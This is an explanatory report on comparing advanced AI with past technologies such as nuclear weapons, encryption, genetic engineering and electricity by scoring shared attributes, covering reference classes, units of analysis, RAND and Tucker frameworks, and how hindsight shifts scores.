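# Scoring advanced AI on the attributes used to compare historical technologies

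## Why forecasters compare AI with past technologies attribute by attribute

Attribute scoring compares artificial intelligence (AI) with older technologies. The scorer picks attributes on which any technology can rank high or low, such as the capital it takes to build or the harm it could do. The scorer then rates AI and the older technologies on each attribute and looks for those whose scores are closest to AI's. Forecasters are interested in this method because there is no historical record of advanced AI, but there are long records of electricity, the internet, nuclear technology, genetic engineering and encryption. If AI resembles one of these in the ways that matter, that technology's history is some guide to how fast AI will spread and how badly it could go wrong.

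Forecasters could use the guidance because their estimates of AI risk differ widely. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried participants, all specialists, put it at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.12%.

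### Reference classes and the outside view

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to learn from. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of car insurance. To estimate one driver's risk of an accident, an insurer looks at the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and can narrow the class by age or type of car.

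Psychologists call this the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case at hand. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, illustrate the difference with a tournament question on whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster took the inside view and reasoned that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths for attention when he feels ignored. Another took the outside view and noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a text classifier to detect outside-view reasoning and found more of it in the rationales of the most accurate forecasters. This finding is a correlation, based on questions that ran from several weeks to a little over a year. They also concede that a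 shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes beat a crude comparison.

In 1976, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was part of a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. According to *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, after about a year he asked everyone to write down how many more months the work would take. A colleague then compared the team with others, and the comparison was grim but turned out to be right. Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that its accuracy was surely a fluke. He argued for the outside view on the more general ground that it shows roughly where the answer lies, provided the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. But Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, observed that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

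### Why a single class fails for AI

Any case belongs to many classes at once, and its probability can change with the class. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it troubles every main interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, borrow an example about a rodeo. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid for admission, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he failed to pay is one in ten if he counts as a Boy Scout and one in three if he counts as a Canadian, and no one else in the crowd belongs to both groups to help decide between the two figures.

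Roth and Tolbert show that the problem is less severe for anyone who makes many predictions, such as a hospital forecasting readmissions for thousands of patients. If two statistical models disagree about a large share of the patients, the hospital can use the outcomes to show that at least one model is wrong. This method doesn't help with a single case, such as the arrival of advanced AI.

A forecast about AI depends on which past technologies the forecaster groups it with. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) treats AI as one of a series of inventions. It reviews upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet and finds no true singularity, meaning a break that left laws and institutions permanently useless. A forecaster relying on that record would expect disruption that societies eventually absorb, although the paper also grants that AI has severe tail risks,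 which it compares with those of nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) groups AI with weapons instead. It finds the popular comparisons with electricity, software and the printing press less productive than a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which are catastrophic and dual-use (they have both ordinary and harmful or military uses). A forecaster who starts from those technologies would expect arms races and a standing danger of mass death.

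AI fits both labels, so neither side is factually wrong, but each has picked the class whose history already contains its conclusion. The choice of class can change an estimate more than a thousandfold. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates for extinction from superhuman AI. Treating AI as a newly intelligent species, and asking what share of other species such newcomers wipe out, gave an average of 6.69%. Treating it as one more alleged threat to humanity, alongside asteroids and bioterrorism, gave about 0.005%. Critics call the resulting exchange "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff thinks the criticism is fair but still finds the exercise useful, because it shows which class a person has to believe in to reach a high or a low number.

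In an October 2005 mailing-list exchange, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no past situation was similar enough to AI to allow an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons do not require such close similarity. A forecaster could collect all past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events, count how often the events happened, and run a regression on the predictions' other characteristics. Yudkowsky answered that a forecaster who has to make up a reference class is no longer taking an outside view. According to a wiki entry, *Inside/Outside View*, if one person compares the internet with agriculture, another compares it with television, and both claim to be taking the outside view, the argument can go no further.

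In an interview that appears in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford, whom he called the expert, on how to choose a reference class. He supposed that Flyvbjerg would say to try several classes and think harder if their forecasts differ. For AI, different classes give very different forecasts, and scoring attributes is one way to think harder about which classes to use.

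### Smaller choices in place of one large one

People who disagree about whether AI is a weapon can still look up what it costs to train a competitive model and ask whether an inspector could count the necessary equipment. Each of these smaller questions has its own evidence, and a person who dislikes the overall result has to say which score is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who believe that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, say that a forecast is only as good as the similarity between the process that produces the new event and the process that produced the old ones. Scoring on attributes forces the forecaster to spell out that similarity, though it cannot guarantee that there is enough of it.

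The comparison cases are the past technologies. The codebook is the set of written rules for what each score means and what evidence counts. The distance between two technologies is the sum of the differences between their scores, and the nearest case is the comparison case at the smallest distance from AI. Hanson's regression would have estimated from data how much each attribute matters, but a regression needs many more cases than attributes, and here there are only a handful of cases. The simple alternative is to count every attribute equally, though that is also a judgment people can dispute.

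### A worked example from RAND

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) scored four technologies on four attributes. The table below has a row for each technology.

| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to compete in development | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
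| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No (as of the 1975 Asilomar conference) | No | Yes |

Most of the table's cells are easy to understand. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, tests and delivery systems, all of which other states can watch for. The internet posed no overt threat to human safety when it began. Encryption runs on hardware but consists mainly of knowledge, algorithms and software, and US export controls could not stop those from spreading. Genetic engineering nearly always involves something physical, such as cell cultures or human subjects, and strict laws already cover much of that work.

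There is no row for AI, so a forecaster has to add one. Security risks and dual use are the easier cells to fill, and "yes" is a reasonable starting point for both. Barriers are harder to rate because sources disagree. Vermeer lists an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise among the things AI shares with nuclear technology. Makrehchi says that AI has far lower barriers than nuclear technology and spreads cheaply once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Both can be right, since Vermeer's claim fits building a leading model and Makrehchi's fits running somebody else's. What "AI" refers to is itself a problem. Physical control is also disputed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes proposals that treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material. Vermeer points out that the end products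 of AI development are weights, code and user interfaces, which are all digital.

With yes-or-no scores, distance is just the number of mismatches. Three ways of filling in the AI row give these counts:

| AI's scores | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on all four | 0 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No on barriers and on physical assets | 2 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 2 |
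| No on barriers only | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

The internet has two possible counts because a scorer could read "decreasing over time" as either a yes or a no.

AI matches nuclear technology exactly if every cell is "yes", and encryption exactly if the cells for barriers and physical assets are changed to "no". Dozens of countries could have acquired nuclear weapons, but by Vermeer's count only ten did. The American government classed strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export for two decades, but motivated users got them anyway. A forecaster who compares AI with nuclear technology would therefore conclude that dangerous AI will probably stay in a few hands, while one who compares it with encryption would conclude that it probably won't. Which comparison fits depends on those two cells, and informed people disagree about both.

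The row with "no" only on barriers is arguably the most natural reading of AI today, if one thinks that chips are controllable and entry is fairly cheap. In that row, nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering tie as the nearest cases because each differs from AI on one attribute. The internet ties with them if its barriers count as low. A forecaster who reports only one of these as the nearest case has chosen it for reasons other than the number of mismatches.

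### When a historical score decides the answer

Scores for past technologies can be in doubt, as AI's are. One example is Vermeer's "no" for genetic engineering on dual use. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and many of them voluntarily stopped certain experiments until they understood the hazards. About 140 people, including scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to decide how the work could resume. A leading fear was of an accident, that modified microbes might escape and cause cancer. Vermeer's "no" describes policy at that time, and Vermeer warns in a note to the table that both the technology and people's sense of the threat have changed since. Vermeer also sets biological weapons aside as a related but separate subject.

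Someone scoring the field as it stands now, with engineered pathogens included, would write "yes". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the same view when they put biological technology beside nuclear technology. That one change gives genetic engineering the scores yes, yes, no, yes, which breaks the three-way tie and makes it the exact match for AI with low barriers and controllable hardware. The result changes without any change in AI, because the scorer has assessed genetic engineering at a different date and defined it differently.

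### A table for governance

Vermeer built the table to learn which past arrangements for governing a technology might suit AI, not to make forecasts. Instead of filling in a row for AI, the report, which covers only generative AI, describes which arrangements might suit it under different conditions. Vermeer suggests that AI which is dangerous, expensive and physically controllable may suit an international structure like the one for nuclear technology, and that AI which poses minimal risks may suit the internet's lighter model. For AI that is accessible but dangerous, Vermeer advises looking to genetic engineering and being cautious about the example of encryption. Encryption can match that kind of AI on every attribute compared, but policymakers have good reason not to copy a policy that failed.

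A dissimilar case can be useful for governance. Hatz argues that we can learn from discovering that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI because the two technologies differ. When forecasters calculate a base rate, however, dissimilar cases only add irrelevant outcomes to the count.

The purpose also shaped the table's contents. Vermeer chose the four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing their governance models for AI, and partly because they differ so much from one another. This is a sensible way to find lessons, but it makes the four technologies a poor sample. The attributes matter to a regulator, but a forecaster would also want to know how fast each technology spread and how far it could act without people. Four yes-or-no attributes also allow only sixteen profiles, so different technologies are bound to share one. Vermeer notes in a footnote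 that the profile that makes AI look like nuclear technology would also describe automated vehicles.

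## Deciding what counts as the technology being scored

Before scoring AI, people have to decide what "AI" refers to, which social scientists call choosing the unit of analysis. A scorer could pick one model, such as a particular release of the system behind ChatGPT. A wider choice is large language models (LLMs), which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and power today's chatbots. Another is agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision and are often built around an LLM. Machine learning covers all software that learns from data, including tools that banks use to assess loan applicants. An even wider choice is everything that people have called AI since 1956. Forecasters who worry about catastrophe usually mean a system that nobody has built yet, one that matches humans at most tasks.

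Some of these units are hard to define. The standard AI textbook counts even a thermostat as a simple kind of "agent", according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. "AI since 1956" is harder still, because people have applied the name to different technologies over time. Another piece in Communications of the ACM recounts that the term first appeared in 1955, in John McCarthy's proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The methods that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics, but most current systems depend on it. Neural networks, the basis of LLMs, were among the topics proposed for Dartmouth but had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. IBM's speech-recognition group, which helped pioneer training on large amounts of data, didn't think of its work as AI at all. Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the term as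 a brand attached to a "rotating cast of technologies". A scorer who chooses this unit therefore can't treat seventy years of history as the record of one technology.

### How the unit changes two scores

Diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through society, depends heavily on whether the technology being scored is AI as a whole or only LLMs. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms and found that fewer than 6% used any of five AI-related technologies, among them machine learning and machine vision. If AI began in 1956, it took more than sixty years to reach that level, which is very slow. LLMs, by contrast, began to spread widely around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a survey of executives in which 54% of firms, weighted by employment, used generative AI such as LLMs, and 78% used AI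 of any kind. LLMs have spread far faster than AI as a whole, although fewer firms use them.

Scoring a narrower unit can reverse the result again. "Thinking" models work through a problem at length before they answer. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that almost a year after these models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically. The diffusion score for a single type of model can therefore depend on one company's product decision.

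These figures differ partly because of the unit, but also because of weighting and question wording. Weighting by employment raises measured adoption because it gives more influence to large firms, which use AI more. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of US firms used AI in a business function, or 32% with this weighting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and asked about "any of its business functions" instead. So the 6% from 2018 and the 54% for generative AI aren't strictly comparable, and the safest way to see the effect of the unit is to compare two answers from the same survey, such as the 78% and the 54%.

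Capital intensity, the money needed to build a technology, also depends on what is being scored. For the AI industry as a whole, it looks enormous. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) puts the 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $412 billion, about 1.31% of US GDP, though not all of it went to AI. A single leading LLM is also very expensive. But the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that the models which match people with advertisements and social media posts are much cheaper to train. A score for machine learning as a whole has to include those models, so it would probably be middling at most.

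Someone who scores AI as a whole still has to decide what counts as AI. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues applied four published methods for identifying AI patents to US patents granted between 1990 and 2019 (*Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, 2022). A keyword search found 67,187 patents, while the US patent office's own method, a machine-learning classifier, found 595,047. Of the patents that at least one method found, fewer than 2% were found by all four. Although the keyword and patent office sets were so different, their scores differed only modestly (0.76 and 0.68) on an index of generality, which is higher when later patents from a wider spread of fields cite the AI patents. The trends differed more, with two methods showing AI patenting accelerating in recent years and the other two showing it slowing.

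### The lamp, the motor and the grid

The comparison technologies need to be defined just as carefully, because "nuclear" can mean the bomb, the power station or the arms-control regime. By Vermeer's count, only ten countries have acquired the bomb, whereas about thirty run nuclear power stations and nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Nuclear" could therefore score low, middling or high on diffusion. The bomb and the power station both rank high on capital intensity, an attribute that hardly makes sense for a treaty.

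"Electricity" is just as loose a term. A lamp is a cheap household purchase. A motor is an investment for a factory owner, who may have to rearrange the whole plant to benefit from it, and a grid is one of the largest things a country builds. Hötte and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the broad patent category for electricity mixed fast-moving inventions with stagnant ones, so an average score for the category might describe none of them well.

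### What 43 works mean by "nuclear"

Hatz's 2025 review covers 43 works that are mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", then followed up the reference lists. Hatz left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. These rules suit a review of policy lessons, but they favour authors who found the comparison useful, so the size of the literature is not evidence that AI and nuclear technology are alike.

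The works that compare AI with nuclear technology focus on very different parts of its history. Some study the years from 1938 to 1945, between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, when the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research secret. Others study the failed post-war plans for international control, the Cold War arms race, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the safety rules for power stations. Hatz's definition of the nuclear domain is broad enough to include a study of the Space Race. Earlier works tended to focus on the 1940s, and more recent ones on later regulation and treaties. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing so quickly that the most relevant comparison changes before researchers have finished studying it.

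The reasons given for comparing AI with nuclear technology are fairly consistent. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to national strategy and could do harm on a global scale. The differences cited also tend to be the same. AI is software, is hard to inspect and is advancing faster. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the early nuclear work, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

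Several of these differences depend on what is counted as the technology. Advanced chips are physical objects, although models are not, and private companies run many nuclear power stations. Critics of the comparison also object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, which is true but compares a whole field with a single product. Most of the scholars in the review reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI is so general, but accept that there could be one in military AI.

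Hatz mainly argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they are not much alike. One reason is that nuclear history provides concepts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted mutual assured destruction into a proposal in which states hold back from racing to superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the Soviet spies who got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because rivals would be close behind and there would be little time. Finally, nuclear history makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

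This is a convincing defence of the policy literature, but anyone forecasting how fast AI will spread still needs the two technologies to be similar in the ways that affect spread.

### One umbrella or many units

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to treat AI as a single broad unit. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they say this thesis covers the "whole umbrella" of AI. That is why they called their essay "AI as Normal Technology" and not "AI as a Normal Technology". The broad unit suits this claim. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, for instance in laws and organisations. If so, a hospital might be slow to change whichever kind of AI it adopts.

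*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), by the same authors, makes a good case for splitting. It describes an imaginary world where "vehicle" is the only word for any form of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. The book argues that ChatGPT has little in common with a bank's loan software in how it works, who uses it and how it fails. I don't think the two positions conflict, because whether a tool works depends on the kind of AI, while the pace at which institutions change may not.

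Figures on use also depend on what counts as AI. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but that figure includes the use of software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. A forecaster interested in medical errors would want the 12% figure.

Bender (2026) calls the umbrella term "AI" part of a marketing pitch. Using one name for systems that predict protein structures, play chess and translate text suggests a single flexible technology, but Bender sees them as separate systems, each built for its own purpose. This is a fair warning about scoring generality, because a scorer could give AI top marks just by adding up what unrelated programs do. The warning applies less when the technology being scored is LLMs, because a single LLM can translate, write code and answer questions.

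Splitting also has drawbacks. Six AI units and five comparison cases make thirty pairs. If the scorer also splits each comparison case into three, there are ninety, and some of those will match closely by chance. Anyone looking for a particular conclusion could probably find a pair to support it. Each unit also has fewer comparable cases. Electricity and the internet are plausible comparisons for AI as a whole, but few historical counterparts come to mind for an agent that runs a company's accounts, and one or two cases are too few for a base rate.

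### Markets and bureaucracies as comparison cases

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi argue that the usual comparisons with machines miss something important about AI. They treat it as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, and compare it with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all work by simplifying. A price reduces everything about how a product was made to one number, and a census reduces a population to categories. On their account, an LLM is a compressed summary of a vast body of text, and it puts its users in contact with the people who wrote that text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues had already argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to see the models primarily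 as intelligent agents.

Farrell and Shalizi propose comparing social technologies by what information they throw away and who gains or loses power as a result. Their example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The grades made trade much easier but also let grain elevator owners mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

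Institutions such as markets and bureaucracies are hard to score alongside electricity or the atomic bomb. The market has no invention date and no meaningful construction cost, so its diffusion speed and capital intensity can only be guessed. Farrell and Shalizi also concentrate on LLMs, and accept that this plays down uses of AI such as protein folding. Their view fits a system that summarises information for people more easily than an agent that acts on its own, although they would reply that markets and bureaucracies also exert power over people without having any intentions.

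Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future, and the five technologies are more practical comparisons for most forecasts. Institutions may still be the better comparison for questions about power. Chinese leaders, for example, have used economic statistics to judge provincial officials, who learned to manipulate the numbers. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation if leaders start to rely on reports written by LLMs. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell adds that new technologies spread slowly partly because people fight over who will benefit from the changes they require. Someone scoring electricity's diffusion could account for those fights without adding markets to the list of cases.

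### Matching the unit to the question

The forecast question should decide the unit. If the question is how many firms will use AI in 2035, a wide unit is best, because a firm that swaps one AI tool for another still counts. If the question is how many countries will be able to train a leading model, the unit should exclude cheap models used for advertising, because including them would make the barriers look too low. The table gives some possible pairings of questions and units.

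| Forecast question | Unit for AI | Comparison at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| How many firms will use AI in 2035? | All AI in business use | Electricity in business use |
| How many countries will train a leading model? | Leading LLMs | Nuclear weapons |
| How often will AI cause serious accidents in industry? | AI systems that control industrial equipment | Nuclear power stations |
| Could AI kill millions of people? | A future system that matches humans at most tasks | Nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens |

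The other rule is to describe AI and the comparison cases at the same level of detail. A chatbot subscription is more like an electric lamp, and a data centre is more like part of the electricity grid. Comparing subscriptions with the grid makes AI look cheap and quick to spread only because the levels don't match, and comparing data centres with lamps makes it look expensive and slow for the same reason. It helps to define each unit in the codebook in one sentence with a start date, such as "nuclear weapons held by states, from 1945" or "LLMs available to the public, from 2022".

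A future system needs a stricter codebook entry, because every score for it is a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor think people may not know whether anyone has built "artificial general intelligence", even after it has happened. The entry should therefore list the tasks the system has to perform and specify which humans it has to match, and scorers should keep its scores separate from those based on records of existing technology.

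## Choosing the attributes, the scale and the date

After defining each technology, the codebook should list the attributes to score. Scorers should have a reason to think that each attribute affects the outcome being forecast. For example, the cost of building a technology affects how many countries will have it, but the inventor's nationality probably doesn't. Scorers should write down their reasons before they score anything, because people who already know which case is nearest to AI can find a reason to include almost any attribute.

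Scorers also need evidence for both old and new technologies. Developers publish AI models' results on standard tests, but there are no comparable results for the electric motor, so test results can't serve as an attribute.

Attributes should overlap as little as possible because the distance between two technologies is the sum of their differences on each attribute. Suppose AI and nuclear technology differ by two points on the cost of building them. If the codebook also lists "barriers to entry", which depend largely on cost, the same difference counts twice and the technologies look four points apart. A quick check is to look for a technology that ranks high on one attribute and low on the other. Barriers and physical assets pass this check in Vermeer's table, since genetic engineering has low barriers but uses materials that a regulator can control.

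An attribute is also useless for finding the nearest case if every comparison case has the same score on it, because it would add the same amount to AI's distance from each one.

### Tucker's framework for dual-use technologies

Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, worked through many of these problems. *Double-Edged Innovations* (Tucker 2010) set out a framework for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and a later version came out in 2012 as the book *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*. The framework was meant to identify which new biological and chemical technologies were dangerous, and which of the dangerous ones governments could do something about. Specialists wrote case studies of 14 technologies, including gene therapy and the synthesis of viral genomes. The framework rates each technology high, medium or low on nine attributes.

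| Group | Attribute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misuse | Ease of misuse | The expertise needed, including know-how that people gain only by practice |
| Risk of misuse | Accessibility | Whether outsiders can get the technology, and what it costs them |
| Risk of misuse | Magnitude of harm | Deaths, injuries, economic costs and social disruption |
| Risk of misuse | Imminence | How soon someone could misuse it |
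| Governability | Embodiment | Whether it is hardware, information or a mixture |
| Governability | Maturity | How far it has moved from research to general sale |
| Governability | Convergence | How many scientific disciplines it combines |
| Governability | Rate of advance | How fast its speed, accuracy or cost is improving |
| Governability | International diffusion | How many countries have it |

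Tucker averaged the scores within each group. Chemical micro process devices are miniature reactors that could make chemical weapons in a small, hidden plant. They scored medium on ease of misuse and high on the other three risk attributes, so their overall risk was high. Gene therapy scored medium on accessibility and low on the other three, so its overall risk was low.

Besides averaging scores, Tucker ranked a technology's risk as medium or high only if it made possible more harm than existing technologies already did. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a magnetic coil to act on part of the brain, is fairly cheap and easy to buy, but Tucker ranked its risk as low because it can harm only one person at a time. A simple sum of differences has no such requirement, so anyone forecasting a catastrophe should look at the score for potential harm separately as well as at the total.

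During the project, Tucker dropped one attribute, whether a technology's dangers had emerged gradually or overnight, because it proved too vague. He also added two, the need for practical know-how and the cost of acquiring the technology. The specialists then had to revise chapters they had already begun. Testing a codebook on two or three cases first would avoid some of that work.

Tucker also left out the intent to misuse a technology, arguing that scoring it would mean guessing at people's motives. Michael Moodie objected to this in *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, his Arms Control Association review of the book. One of the book's historical chapters describes how the insecticide Amiton became a nerve agent only because people in government and industry worked to make it one. Moodie has a point, since intent clearly affects the outcome, but including an attribute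 that scorers can only guess at would make the scores less reliable.

Moodie also wondered whether another group of equally expert scorers would have reached the same conclusions. Tucker's own results changed between the two versions. In 2010, viral genome synthesis and micro process devices both ranked high on risk and on governability, but in the book only micro process devices did. Psychoactive drug development rose from low governability to at least medium.

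Tucker's list would need changes before anyone used it to forecast AI. It omits generality and autonomy, and some of its attributes overlap. For instance, how soon someone could misuse a technology depends partly on its maturity. The overlap between these two matters less in Tucker's framework, which puts them in separate averages, than it would if all the scores were added together.

### Yes or no, ordered levels, or measurements

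Yes-or-no scores are quick to assign, but they don't capture gradual differences well. Vermeer had to write "decreasing over time" for the internet's barriers because neither yes nor no was right.

Measurements such as dollars, years or deaths contain the most information, and other people can check them. But a sum of dollars and years means nothing until the scorer converts both to a common scale, and autonomy has no obvious unit. One attribute can also outweigh all the others. A national electricity grid costs many thousands of times as much as an encryption program, and a gap that large would make every other difference between them negligible.

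Ordered levels are a compromise, because they rank technologies without specifying how far apart they are. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Concluding Observations*, a table adapted partly from Tucker's work describes the legitimate, non-military uses of nuclear technology as "limited", those of biology as "extensive" and those of information technology as "unlimited". *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, a set of slides about the jobs machine learning could affect, uses five levels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Ten people scored each of 2,059 work activities.

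Adding up ordered levels is misleading because the sum treats every step as equally large. On an attribute for potential harm, one step might separate a few deaths from a few hundred, and another might separate millions of deaths from the death of everyone alive. The order also has to describe the technology itself. Tucker ranked maturity by how easy a technology is to govern at each stage, so late development was high, commercial sale was medium and early research was low. That order makes sense for governance, but in a distance calculation it would put early research closer to commercial sale than to late development.

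The rest of this report uses a five-level scale, from 0 to 4, for each of the six attributes. This allows 15,625 different profiles, compared with sixteen for Vermeer's four yes-or-no questions. The largest possible distance between two profiles is 24. A finer scale would require scorers to make distinctions that the evidence rarely supports. The table gives the two ends of the scale for each attribute.

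| Attribute | Score of 0 | Score of 4 | Why it could affect a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | One narrow use | Uses in almost every industry | Broad technologies can change whole economies |
| Diffusion speed | Little use after decades | Most possible users within a few years | Fast spread leaves less time to adapt |
| Capital intensity | One person can afford to build it | Only the richest states and companies can | High costs limit the number of builders |
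| Dual use | Harmful uses are easy to separate from ordinary ones | The same product serves for both | Controls are harder when the uses are inseparable |
| Autonomy | Does nothing unless a person operates it | Pursues goals for long periods without people | Harm may not need a human decision |
| Destructive ceiling | Could harm a few people at a time | Could threaten human survival | It limits how bad a catastrophe could be |

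The five comparison cases are Vermeer's four technologies and electricity, which has a much longer record of use across the economy. All the scores, for these cases and for AI, only illustrate the procedure. They depend on judgement as well as evidence, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate.

### What hindsight does to a score

Scorers know how the older technologies turned out, but not how AI will. Nuclear weapons show how much this matters. Asked in March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests, President John F. Kennedy said that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He also described a possible 1970s in which as many as 25 countries had the weapons.

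The number of states that have developed nuclear weapons has never exceeded the ten in Vermeer's count, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counts nine nuclear-armed states today in a summary of its latest yearbook (SIPRI, 2026).

The score for how readily nuclear weapons spread would therefore have depended on the year. In 1948 only the United States had them, and according to Vermeer some American policymakers expected that monopoly to last, so 0 would have seemed reasonable. The Soviet Union tested a bomb the next year. By 1963 a scorer who shared Kennedy's fears might have chosen 3, and a scorer today would probably choose 1.

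Kennedy's remark, which Vermeer calls a prediction, was a warning about what might happen if diplomacy failed, so it would be unfair to say that he was simply wrong. Governments agreed to a limited test ban later that year and a non-proliferation treaty in 1968. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) finds that the United States and other countries have been relatively successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, today's low score partly reflects those efforts, and a forecaster who uses it to predict that dangerous AI will spread slowly is assuming that governments will try as hard again.

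Other forecasts of proliferation were also poor. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed predictions made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found persistent errors, mostly from being too pessimistic. One likely reason is that it is easier to see which countries could build a bomb than which ones will decide to. People scoring AI today could make the same mistake by treating what a system could do as what people will do with it.

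### An assessment of AI from 2017

Scores for AI can also go out of date within a few years. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, December 2017) listed eight features that made a task suitable for machine learning. Three of them reflected limits on what the software could do. A suitable task did not need long chains of reasoning that drew on common sense or varied background knowledge. It could tolerate errors and did not need provably correct answers. It also came with a large digital set of examples pairing inputs with outputs.

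None of those limits holds at the end of 2026. Models now reason at length before they answer, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write mathematical proofs that a separate program can check line by line. An LLM can also take on an unfamiliar task from a written request, without labelled examples. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote that we were "very far" from artificial general intelligence, but a scorer could no longer assume that.

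Other parts of the assessment have held up better. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell wrote that machine learning does well when the goal is clear and a computer can tell good solutions from bad ones. This general principle fits programming and formal proof quite accurately, and AI later made great progress in both, even though the specific limits in the assessment seemed to rule them out. They also noted that neural networks were poor at explaining their decisions. Today's models will write an explanation on request, but it may not describe how they reached the answer.

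Brynjolfsson and Mitchell said that their list applied to the dominant method of the time, which trained neural networks on labelled examples, and that other methods might suit other tasks. A scorer who treated the list as a description of AI in general would have scored the systems that followed too low on both generality and autonomy.

### Three ways to choose the date

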